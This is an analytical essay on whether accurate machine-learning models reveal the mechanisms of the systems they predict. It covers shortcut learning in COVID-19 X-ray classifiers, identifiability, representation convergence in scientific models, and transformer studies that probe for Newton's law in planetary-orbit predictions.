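In 2020 many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering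 on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not fully explain the drop.

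*Saliency maps*, which estimate how much each pixel affects the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right. To test whether the markers affected the diagnosis, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

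They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The new marker raised the log odds for the negative image by 13.85, enough to turn a probability of 0.1 per cent into 99.9 per cent. Only four of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. For the positive image, the swap lowered the log odds by 5.63, and no random patch lowered them further. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can dominate the output but not how often it does. In a similar test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the log odds by 6.57.

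This looks more like a structural failure than underspecification. A network could score perfectly on the held-out test by recognising the source of each image, but would miss infected patients with normal-looking lungs if it used only the lungs. Retraining with a new seed would not remove the advantage of recognising the source, although it might change which of the many differences between the sources a network used. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that published studies usually gave directions for training a model rather than releasing the model itself. The team therefore trained and audited hundreds of models to reflect the variation that randomness in training could produce.

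The saliency maps were useful here because they highlighted the markers, but they highlighted the lungs in the same way. The researchers could tell that only the model's use of the markers was a fault because they already knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

### A confound that holds everywhere

Testing on images from new hospitals revealed that the networks relied on the markers, because lettering differs between hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that other shortcuts may also work at new hospitals. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and those networks also worked on images from the other hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common in one sex everywhere, a diagnostic network could become more accurate by detecting sex, without using any information from the lungs. Patients' positioning also differed between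 positive and negative images, and the difference was similar in both sets of hospitals.

They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This estimate is rough because, although half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals and they showed that shortcuts could account for some of the rest, they did not measure how much.

Oh and Jin consider an extreme version of the positioning example, in which sick patients always have one posture and healthy patients another, in every population that hospitals can sample. One network diagnoses from the lungs and another from the posture. They make the same prediction for every X-ray that anyone can collect, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and score at every new hospital. More testing cannot distinguish them unless it includes a hospital that breaks the pattern, where the posture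 network would fail.

A single sick patient in the healthy posture would distinguish the two networks, because they would give different diagnoses. No such patient turns up naturally, but a researcher could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or find a ward where staff X-ray every patient in the same position. Both methods require the researcher to suspect posture and to know how to vary it separately from the disease. That knowledge has to come from medicine, because the networks' scores don't provide it. The engineer who closes one valve and leaves the other open relies on the same kind of knowledge.

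Real confounds are seldom this perfect, so ordinary testing can detect more than the example suggests. If one sick patient in 1,000 has the healthy posture, a collection of 50,000 sick patients contains about 50 of them, and a stratified test on those 50 would distinguish the two networks. The average score over all the patients would hardly reveal the difference. Testing can therefore often catch the confound, but only after somebody thinks to group the patients by posture. A saliency map that highlights the shoulders may suggest that grouping.

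### A perfect predictor that works differently

Even a model that is right on every possible input and uses no misleading features may have internal steps unlike the system's. For example, a bricklayer might lay one brick on the first day, two on the second, three on the third and so on. One program predicts the total after n days by adding up the daily counts. Another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both are always right. A faithful explanation of the second program is that it multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, but this does not describe how the bricks were laid.

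A scientist who knows only that her model is perfectly accurate and its explanation perfectly faithful cannot tell which kind of program she has. If she has the first kind, her belief about the system's structure is true. Oh and Jin argue that she still doesn't know it, because her belief is true by luck, and the same evidence would have supported a false belief if she had the second kind.

Both programs give the right answer for every n, so the difference between them matters only when someone changes the system itself. If the bricklayer takes the third day off, the user of the first program can delete the third step and get the new total, but the formula has no step for the third day. Similarly, an engineer may want to know what happens when a part of a machine is replaced, and a model that predicts the existing machine's behavior perfectly may contain nothing that corresponds to that part.

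One reply is to allow only models that share the system's causal organisation, so that a faithful explanation of the model also describes the system. Oh and Jin accept this but point out that the modeller assumed the structure rather than discovering it from the model's accuracy. The constraint also covers only what the modeller specified. If it forces a network to estimate lung damage before making a diagnosis, the network can no longer substitute posture for lung damage, but the constraint does not determine how the network carries out each step.

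### Making a question about mechanism answerable

Physicists faced this problem before they used neural networks. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in particle physics and astronomy, calls a model correctly specified only if it contains the right causal structure. According to the review, no diagnostic can confirm that a model meets this strict definition. A test of fit compares the model's output with the data, so a model that produces the right distribution by the wrong process will pass.

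A failed test can also be hard to interpret. In 2011 the OPERA experiment recorded neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but the cause was faulty equipment in the timing system. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues sensibly recommend running many different diagnostics and repeating them after each correction to the model. Their negative result is not a case against testing, because every passed test rules out the models that would have failed it. No one could have confirmed Newton's laws by their standard either. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, notes that physicists tested those laws for over two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold.

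If tests of fit cannot settle a question about mechanism, a scientist needs to say what could. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) calls such a question *identified* when every mechanism compatible with the observed data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. If two mechanisms produce exactly the same data but imply different answers, any method that uses only the data must behave the same way under both, so a single definite answer will be wrong under one of them. A method that chooses at random will still be wrong at least half the time under one of the mechanisms. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help distinguish them.

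McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants that had round, yellow seeds, the offspring were round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green in the ratio 9:3:3:1. In Mendel's theory, each plant has two hereditary factors for each trait and passes on one of them at random. A deliberately silly rival theory ignores the parents and decides each trait with a weighted coin that gives the dominant form (round or yellow) three times in four. The rival predicts

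¾ × ¾ = 9/16, ¾ × ¼ = 3/16, ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 and ¼ × ¼ = 1/16,

which is the same ratio. No number of offspring from that cross can separate the theories. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled-green plant separates them easily: Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, and the rival predicts 9:3:3:1 again.

McCormick then trained small neural networks to predict the offspring from the parents' visible traits, with 60 random seeds for each of two datasets. One dataset contained only the original cross between hybrids. The other contained four kinds of cross, labelled by type, including the one that separates the theories. McCormick had all the networks predict the result of that cross and measured the spread of their predictions by adding up how far the four probabilities were from the average prediction. Among networks with nearly the best held-out scores, the average spread was 0.095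 for those trained on the first dataset and 0.029 for those trained on the second.

The second group's closer agreement is expected, because those networks had trained on the same cross they were tested on. The simulation still illustrates well that the useful data were of a new kind. The first group's spread, though larger, understates how wrong its predictions could be. The two theories' predictions for the separating cross differ by 0.625 on the same scale, so networks could agree to within 0.095 and all be close to the wrong theory.

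McCormick asks researchers who claim to have found a mechanism to publish a short "mechanism card" with the claim. The card would state their assumptions about the system and about how their measurements relate to it, and which questions those assumptions settle. It would also name at least one observation that would prove the proposed mechanism wrong. If several mechanisms remain possible, the researchers should report them all and test their claims under interventions or new conditions where those mechanisms predict different results. McCormick is especially worried about language models, which can combine incompatible explanations into one fluent account.

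These demands still allow for partial evidence. McCormick accepts that it can rule out explanations, put limits on an effect and justify provisional action, as long as researchers label it as partial. A team can list on a card only the assumptions it knows it is making, so a team that had never thought about posture would leave it off.

### Believing outputs without seeing inside

According to *computational reliabilism*, people can be justified in believing a model's results even if accuracy and explanations cannot establish structure and nobody understands how the model works inside. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán bases this justification on three kinds of evidence. Technical evidence includes validation against measurements and a history of success. Scientific evidence includes the involvement of experts and agreement with established knowledge.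 Social evidence comes from open debate among scientists about whether to accept the results.

Durán does not think that accuracy is enough to justify believing a model's output. One of his examples is a network trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Its AUC was about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. When the developers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still holds that the network's output does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the developers did not connect their facial measurements to any accepted theory of either.

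He contrasts this with a system from BenevolentAI, which suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Scientists could compare the suggestion with what they knew about how the virus enters cells. They then debated in print the risk that the drug would weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and did more laboratory work.

Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that tracking outcomes is enough to justify belief in a model's predictions. They object only when someone uses it to support a claim about mechanism. Durán's scientific evidence is the kind of outside knowledge they say such a claim needs. That knowledge would also have helped with the X-ray networks, because an expert who asked where the images came from could have spotted the problem without examining any network. The posture confound would be harder to catch, since the network would pass every technical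 check and its diagnoses would agree with the doctors'.

Scorzato takes the opposite position to Durán, arguing that people must be able to interpret any model before they can assess its reliability. Every estimate of error rests on assumptions, because infinitely many models fit the same data and any further prediction will agree with some of them. A traditional scientific theory has relatively few assumptions, which people can examine, but a deep network has so many adjustable parameters that its assumptions are very hard to examine, and statistics alone cannot establish whether they are acceptable.

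Scorzato's argument is too strong as a claim about all uses of a model. The held-out guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the test cases, and people can check that by examining how the data were collected, without interpreting the network. The argument is much more convincing when the model will face conditions that the test did not cover, because the size of the error then depends on how the network extrapolates, which nobody has measured.

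Scorzato also exempts cases where someone checks each output by other means. A network that proposes new materials or drugs can be wrong most of the time and still save work, because researchers can identify the good proposals with laboratory tests. But those tests cannot reveal good candidates that the network never proposed. When missed cases matter, as in checking whether a company has broken the rules, users need an estimate of the network's own reliability. They also need one when there is no time for a separate check, as in controlling a dangerous machine in real time.

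On a third view, a model can help people understand a system without resembling it. Oh and Jin attribute this view to the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who compares neural networks to the highly idealised models that scientists already use. A physicist can learn about a real slope from an imaginary frictionless one. For Sullivan, a network can similarly offer a *how-possibly* explanation, which gives possible causes of a phenomenon without necessarily showing how it actually comes about. If a network that predicts a river's flow relies heavily on snow depth, for instance, hydrologists have a reason to investigate snowmelt.

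Oh and Jin accept this use of a model only if outside knowledge supports the features it relies on. The network alone cannot distinguish a real feature of the river from one that merely happens to predict well in the training data. Snow depth is a serious candidate for a real feature because hydrologists already know that snow melts into rivers and can measure how much. The same network might also rely on a gauge's serial number, and an equally faithful explanation of the network would list that too.

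### Do better models converge on the same picture?

A more direct way to defend the original inference is to compare many models. If networks with different designs and training data develop similar internal descriptions of matter, and those descriptions become more alike as the networks improve, the networks may all be discovering how matter is really organised. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, based on image and language models.

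Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, looked for the same effect in 59 models, including interatomic potentials, protein models and models that read molecules as strings of text. They gave the models the same structures and recorded each model's *representation* of every structure, the list of numbers in its last hidden layer. Their main measure of similarity depends on whether two models place the same structures close together. Potentials with smaller energy errors had representations more like those of the best potential. Some models that read text strings resembled models that read atomic positions more closely than image and language models had resembled each other in earlier work.

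This agreement is evidence that the models' internal representations are not arbitrary. It supports a claim about the structure of matter only if nothing else explains the agreement, and there are other possible explanations, such as shared training data. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data influenced the representations more than the models' architecture did. Two versions of a potential called MACE had very similar designs, but the one trained on small organic molecules had sharply different representations from the one trained on materials.

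The models also resembled each other where they performed poorly. When the researchers tested potentials on molecules very unlike the materials in their training data, nearly all produced almost the same representation, which contained little information. By their global measures, the models agreed more closely on these molecules than on the familiar materials, but the potential whose errors the researchers plotted had larger energy errors on the molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet encode truly universal structure and remain limited by their training data and *inductive bias* (a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data allow several).

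How much models converge also depends on the measure of similarity. Suppose one model places three molecules at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another places them at distances 1, 4 and 9. A measure that compares only the order of the neighbours finds perfect agreement, but one that checks whether the distances are in proportion does not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this explains much of the dispute over image and language models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had corrected the similarity scores for chance agreement and found that larger models still shared more near neighbours, while scores on a global measure largely stopped rising with model size. Shi and colleagues show that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers take the highest score over all pairs of layers, so they regard global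 convergence as an open question. The results for scientific models are less vulnerable to this problem because Edamadaka and colleagues compared only the last hidden layer and found similar patterns with local and global measures.

Shi and colleagues also trained small image networks of the same design on the same images, using one of two training objectives for each network. Two networks with the same objective shared, on average, 72 per cent of each image's ten nearest neighbours for one objective and 64 per cent for the other. Networks with different objectives shared only 31 per cent. The images were the same in every case, so the objective clearly affected how the networks represented them. Interatomic potentials mostly learn to predict the same quantities, energies and forces, which may explain part of their agreement.

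Even complete agreement would leave the bricklayer problem unsolved, because two models can arrange molecules the same way and do different calculations with them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more broadly, on philosophical grounds, to treating convergence of representations as evidence for a single underlying reality. Comparing representations has a more modest use as a warning sign. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that an accurate model whose representation is unlike those of other accurate models may be overfitted, and a developer can act on that suspicion without assuming that the majority is right.

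### Which uses need a claim about structure

Testing a model's outputs is enough when people use the model under the conditions of the test and care about its average accuracy. If posture and disease are correlated across all of a hospital's patients, the network that uses posture will be right as often as the one that uses the lungs. But if staff start to X-ray everyone in the same position, that correlation will end and the posture network will fail. Its earlier accuracy will have given the hospital no warning.

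Tests can also cover many questions that seem to be about structure. An engineer who wants to know what happens when one valve closes can collect records in which operators close it. If a model predicts those records correctly across all settings, the engineer can rely on it for that purpose without knowing what it computes. This approach works whenever someone can make the relevant change safely and often enough.

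Using a model for measurement requires more than accuracy, but not a full account of the mechanism. Žliobaitė, whose two temperature models disagreed systematically despite similar errors, recommends training several acceptable versions of a measuring model and checking that their readings agree. A developer might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for better agreement. The comparison does not show which version is valid if they disagree, or guarantee that they are accurate if they agree. Models that fail this check may still be good for forecasting or ranking.

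A claim about structure is necessary when a prediction has to hold under conditions that nobody can test beforehand. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, treats engineering models mainly as instruments of prediction, yet argues that only models that can discover a mechanism can predict reliably beyond the situations used to fit them. The argument assumes that physical systems obey differential equations with few and simple terms. This is reasonable in the fields Rowan discusses, such as heat transfer and the mechanics of solids and fluids, where engineers have much independent evidence for the equations. McCormick would still want engineers to state the assumption, because a preference for simple equations is a way of choosing between mechanisms that fit the data equally well. Even the right equations may not be enough if the data do not determine their parameters,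 as the early epidemic forecasts showed.

People also need to know the structure when they plan a change that could separate a predictor from the cause. In the nineteenth century, many people believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells did predict disease, and McCormick notes that the sanitary reforms based on this theory often improved health. A city could have successfully used smell to decide which districts to clean first. But covering up the smell while leaving sewage in the drinking water would have removed the predictor without stopping the disease.

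## A planetary-orbit model tested for Newton's law of gravity

Planetary motion is a convenient place to check whether a model that predicts well has also learned the mechanism, because physicists know the mechanism and can simulate as much data as they like. It also comes with two famous descriptions. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r, its size is

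F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. For a single planet the two descriptions predict the same positions. Newton's also gives the force itself, and it applies to falling objects, tides and planets that pull on one another.

Two research groups have trained neural networks on simulated orbits and checked whether the networks learned Newton's law of gravity. The first group's network predicted accurately but showed no sign of the law. The second group found that some networks encoded ellipses and others encoded forces, depending on how many past positions the network received.

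### How the inductive bias probe works

People who know a mechanism can draw good conclusions about a new question from very little data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave a trained model a little data about a new task and examined how the model extrapolated, which revealed its inductive bias.

The test needs a proposed mechanism, called a *world model*, which consists of a set of possible states and a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. For orbits, x is a record of past positions, and the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A simpler example is a walk along a line of five positions, where each input is a list of moves (left, right or stay) and the state is the walker's current position. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both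 end at position 2.

To test a model on the walk, the researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each position. They label a few lists of moves with the value of the position where each list ends, fine-tune the model on them, and record its predictions for other lists. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original model with a new random assignment. If the model works with positions, two lists that end in the same place should get the same prediction every time, and lists that end in different places should often get different ones.

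Write m_D for the model after fine-tuning on dataset D. The inductive bias towards *respecting state* is

R-IB = P( m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) = φ(X′) ),

and the inductive bias towards *distinguishing state* is

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ),

where the probabilities cover random pairs of inputs and random datasets. Both measures are necessary, because a model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Two different positions receive the same random label half the time, so even an ideal model has a raw D-IB of about one half. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

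Orbits have continuous states and outputs, so exact agreement is too strict. The general version measures how well the prediction for one input can be worked out from the prediction for another:

Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ],

where h comes from a chosen set of functions and ℓ is a loss. In the orbit experiment h left the prediction unchanged and ℓ was the squared difference, so the formula becomes −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]. It is close to zero when the fine-tuned models nearly always give the two inputs similar outputs.

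How similar the outputs should be depends on the states. Vafa and colleagues find out with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state directly and fits the same small datasets:

m*_D = the function g that minimises the average of ℓ( g(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) over D.

The oracle's predictions give a value I*(x, x′) for every pair of inputs. The final measure is the tested model's average over the pairs for which the oracle's value lies between s and s′:

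IB(s, s′) = E[ Î(X, X′) | s ≤ I*(X, X′) ≤ s′ ].

Plotted against the oracle's own values, a model that extrapolates by the true state lies on the 45-degree line.

The more common test is a *linear probe*, which tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity matches some quantity of interest. If it does, the activity contains information about that quantity. But many quantities may pass this test at once, and it does not show which of them the network uses. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it measures only the model's behavior after fine-tuning.

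### Accurate orbits and poor forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of positions from solar systems with one to ten planets. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, much as a language model treats words. The data came to about 20 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

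The predictions on held-out solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Their mean squared error was smaller than that of repeating the last position, by a factor of about 6,000 one step ahead and about 1,000 at 100 steps ahead.

The inductive bias probe gave very different results. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the state. After fine-tuning, the model often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

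They also tested the model's force predictions directly. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of the sun's eight planets, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted the forces well, so the labels were sufficient for a model that knew the state.

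Next they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in a larger set of simulated systems, and applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance and varies by less than a factor of two. The true force between the same two bodies is almost 20,000 times weaker at 42 AU than at 0.3 AU. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when run on the oracle's predictions.

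Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. A more likely explanation is that no short formula in the masses and the distance fits that function, so the search returns a different poor approximation for each sample. The result is still strong evidence that the transformer did not learn Newton's law.

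A more serious objection is that the planet's mass barely affects this data. Under Newton's theory, making a planet 100 times heavier, from a millionth to a ten-thousandth of the sun's mass, increases the force on it 100 times but shortens its orbital period by only 0.005 per cent. If the heavier planet is 10 AU from its star, the star wobbles by about 0.001 AU, less than a tenth of the width of a bin. No method could work out the planet's mass from such positions, yet the oracle received it as part of the state. As with some parameters in epidemic models, the mass is not practically identifiable.

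The researchers dealt with this in the force experiments. For the eight planets, they scaled each orbit's largest force to 1, which removes the effect of the masses. In the larger experiment, they included two labelled points from every test system, though a model that had learned that the force falls with the square of the distance would need only one. The main probe had neither safeguard, so missing information may explain part of its poor result.

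Missing information about the masses does not fully explain the poor results. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be determined from the relative motion. They also made the probe's task easier by giving it two labelled points from each test orbit. The results were again far from the oracle's, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

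They also gave three general-purpose language models from the first half of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's full path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since, so it is weak evidence about current ones. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the group was asking only whether models had so far progressed from making predictions to having a world model, not whether they could.

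### Legal moves in Othello

The same researchers applied the simpler measures to Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8-by-8 board. They trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games. The state is the arrangement of tiles on the board, which the networks were not given. The transformer's most probable next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it.

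Two different boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves, so it tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. Next-move prediction rewards this, because a transformer can reread the whole game at every turn and needs to work out only as much of the board as the next move requires.

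The Othello results also raise doubts about the probe. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an untrained transformer with random weights in the same way. It scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it, so by these measures training on 20 million games had not improved the network. But on the new task of deciding which colour had more tiles, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent, so training had clearly taught it something about the board.

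Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores do better on such tasks. They support this with correlations between task performance and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but report them without their signs. For accuracy on a task about the edge squares, they report 0.96, but recalculating the correlation from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.96, so networks with better probe scores were less accurate. One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this correlation, but the correlation among the five trained networks alone is also negative, at about −0.6. These figures give no reason to expect a model with a better probe score to be more useful on a new task.

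The scores also depend on the size of the small datasets. When the researchers increased the size from 10 examples to 500, the trained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. A probe score therefore reflects both the model and how it was fine-tuned. The orbit result is more convincing than the Othello scores because it does not rest on the probe alone, since the direct force predictions also failed.

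### What the bins did to the map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) set out to explain the failure and fix it, starting with the bins. The transformer represents each bin's token by a list of 768 numbers, which are random when training starts. At first, neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which ones are close together.

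Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover each bin's coordinate from its list of numbers in the transformer that Vafa's group had released. The fit had an R² of about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly from −50 to 50 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances reliably, and so cannot calculate a force that depends on distance.

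This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not prove it. The same transformer predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so it must have contained accurate location information in some form. They accept that the map could exist in a form that a linear probe misses. Showing that the bins caused the failure would require retraining the original model with a better map and repeating the force tests.

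They did show how a map like this depends on the number of bins. In small experiments on sine waves, with V bins and D training tokens, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained part about 2.5 times larger, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. Finer bins therefore need considerably more data for an equally good map. Coarser bins make the map easier to learn but make each prediction less precise.

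The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that it has no map to learn. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. In a rollout, small errors in continuous coordinates build up until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. They made the network more robust by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

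L = Σᵢ | rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀) |².

Here each r is a position, each ε is random noise, and σ sets the amount of noise. A σ of 0.1 gave the best results. Each network then received 50 positions and generated the next 50. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates did better than bins at every dataset size. Without the noise, continuous coordinates did worse than bins on the larger datasets, which were closer in size to those of Vafa and colleagues.

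### Ellipses from a long context, forces from a short one

Better coordinates did not by themselves produce Newton's law. The deciding factor was the *context length*, the number of past positions available to the network. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration from its current position. Over a short time step Δt, the acceleration is approximately (rᵢ₊₁ − 2rᵢ + rᵢ₋₁)/Δt², so

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − Δt²·GM·rᵢ/|rᵢ|³,

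where M is the mass of the star. The last two positions are enough to predict the next one, provided that the network can calculate the pull of the star. A network with 100 past positions has another option, which is to work out the shape of the ellipse from all of them and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of network and used linear probes to look for the force, the lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes, and a vector for the ellipse's direction and elongation. The table shows the approximate R² of the best probe in any layer.

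| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The typical error is ten times as large at an R² of 0.9 as at an R² of 0.999. But 0.9 is still high, so each network contained a good deal of information about the other's quantities. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

The long-context network predicted better because, as Liu and colleagues explain, fitting an ellipse is more robust to noise than calculating forces from one moment to the next. To illustrate, suppose each recorded position has an independent error of size s. Extending the line through the last two positions, rᵢ₋₁ and rᵢ, by ten steps gives 11rᵢ − 10rᵢ₋₁, which has an error of √(11² + 10²)·s, or about 15s. A curve fitted to 100 positions averages out most of their errors.

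Because the positions are noisy, a developer who chose between these networks by prediction error would choose the less mechanistic one, which encodes ellipses. If the positions were exact, both methods could predict every orbit almost perfectly, and the choice between them would be a case of underspecification. Retraining the long-context network with new seeds would probably not make it use forces, because nothing in the training rewards it for doing so. Liu and colleagues got a network to use forces by withholding the older positions, an architectural choice they made because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

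Whether the ellipse network is inferior depends on its use. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that world models are not unique and that the ellipse is a valid one. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. If a model only has to predict undisturbed orbits, many internal methods will work equally well. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems whose motion doesn't follow a simple curve for long. He also advises against strictly limiting context in general, because some tasks need a long memory, and prefers that only some parts of a network focus on recent inputs.

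Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would also predict motion unlike anything in its training data. They did not test this, and it would hold for some changes but not others. If a collision knocked the planet into a new orbit, a two-position network could predict correctly again once it had two positions from after the collision, while a network that fits an ellipse to the whole record would mix the old orbit with the new one. If a second star arrived, both networks would fail. The two-position network has learned only the pull of one star at a fixed place, because its training data had no examples with a second star.

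### How far the two experiments can be compared

The second experiment was much easier than the first, in ways that favour the short context. Every orbit that Liu and colleagues simulated had GM = 1, so acceleration was the same function of position in every example and the network never had to estimate a mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, stars had between half and five times the sun's mass, so the pull on a planet after the same two positions could vary tenfold. A network would need at least a third position to infer the star's mass from the bend in the path.

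The time step matters too. Half of the original sequences had a step of six months, in which the Earth travels halfway round the sun. The formula for the next position assumes a short step and fails over that distance, so a context of two positions could not have fixed the original model without other changes to the task. Liu and colleagues do mention that they used only one time step.

*From Kepler to Newton* also did not apply the inductive bias probe to its own networks, which could pass the linear probes and still fail that one. The title of Liu's blog post, which continues "They learn Kepler's laws!", also goes beyond the evidence if it refers to the original transformer, because the networks that encoded ellipses used continuous coordinates and simpler data. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that it is "impossible to learn" Newton's law without the right inductive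 biases, but the experiments show only that the networks did not learn it under certain conditions.

### Whether a network uses the force that a probe can decode

A linear probe would be expected to score highly on the two-position network even if the network never calculated a force. By the approximation above, the acceleration is close to a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. If the network's internal activity contains all three positions, a linear probe can combine them into an estimate of the force, regardless of how the network made its prediction. For a circular orbit of radius 1, with the step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, this estimate is within about 0.3 per cent of the true value. It is far less accurate when a planet on an elongated orbit passes close to the sun, so it probably does not account for the whole score of 0.999.

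Arithmetic offers a clear case of a network that contains a quantity without using it in the expected way. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a digit of a number N written in base B. The digit in position D is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15. Three networks averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on new combinations of N and B. Linear probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, both from the network's activity at the place where it reads D. It would be natural to conclude that the network calculates the quotient there and passes it on to produce the answer.

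Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing the information flowing from that place to the answer, while a network worked on one problem, with the corresponding information from another problem. If this route carried the quotient, using information from a problem with a different N should have changed the answer. The answer never changed when the second problem differed only in N or only in B. When it differed in D, the network gave the second problem's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The route therefore carried D, not the quotient that the probes had found. Several of these quantities were also easy to decode from untrained networks with random weights.

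The result concerns one route in a small network, but other work is consistent with it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), a study of models that generate video, reports that physical information was easiest to decode from different layers than those where interference most affected the physics of the video. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats an ordinary probe as evidence only of what can be decoded. The survey counts it as evidence about mechanism when researchers use the direction found by the probe to change the network's behaviour.

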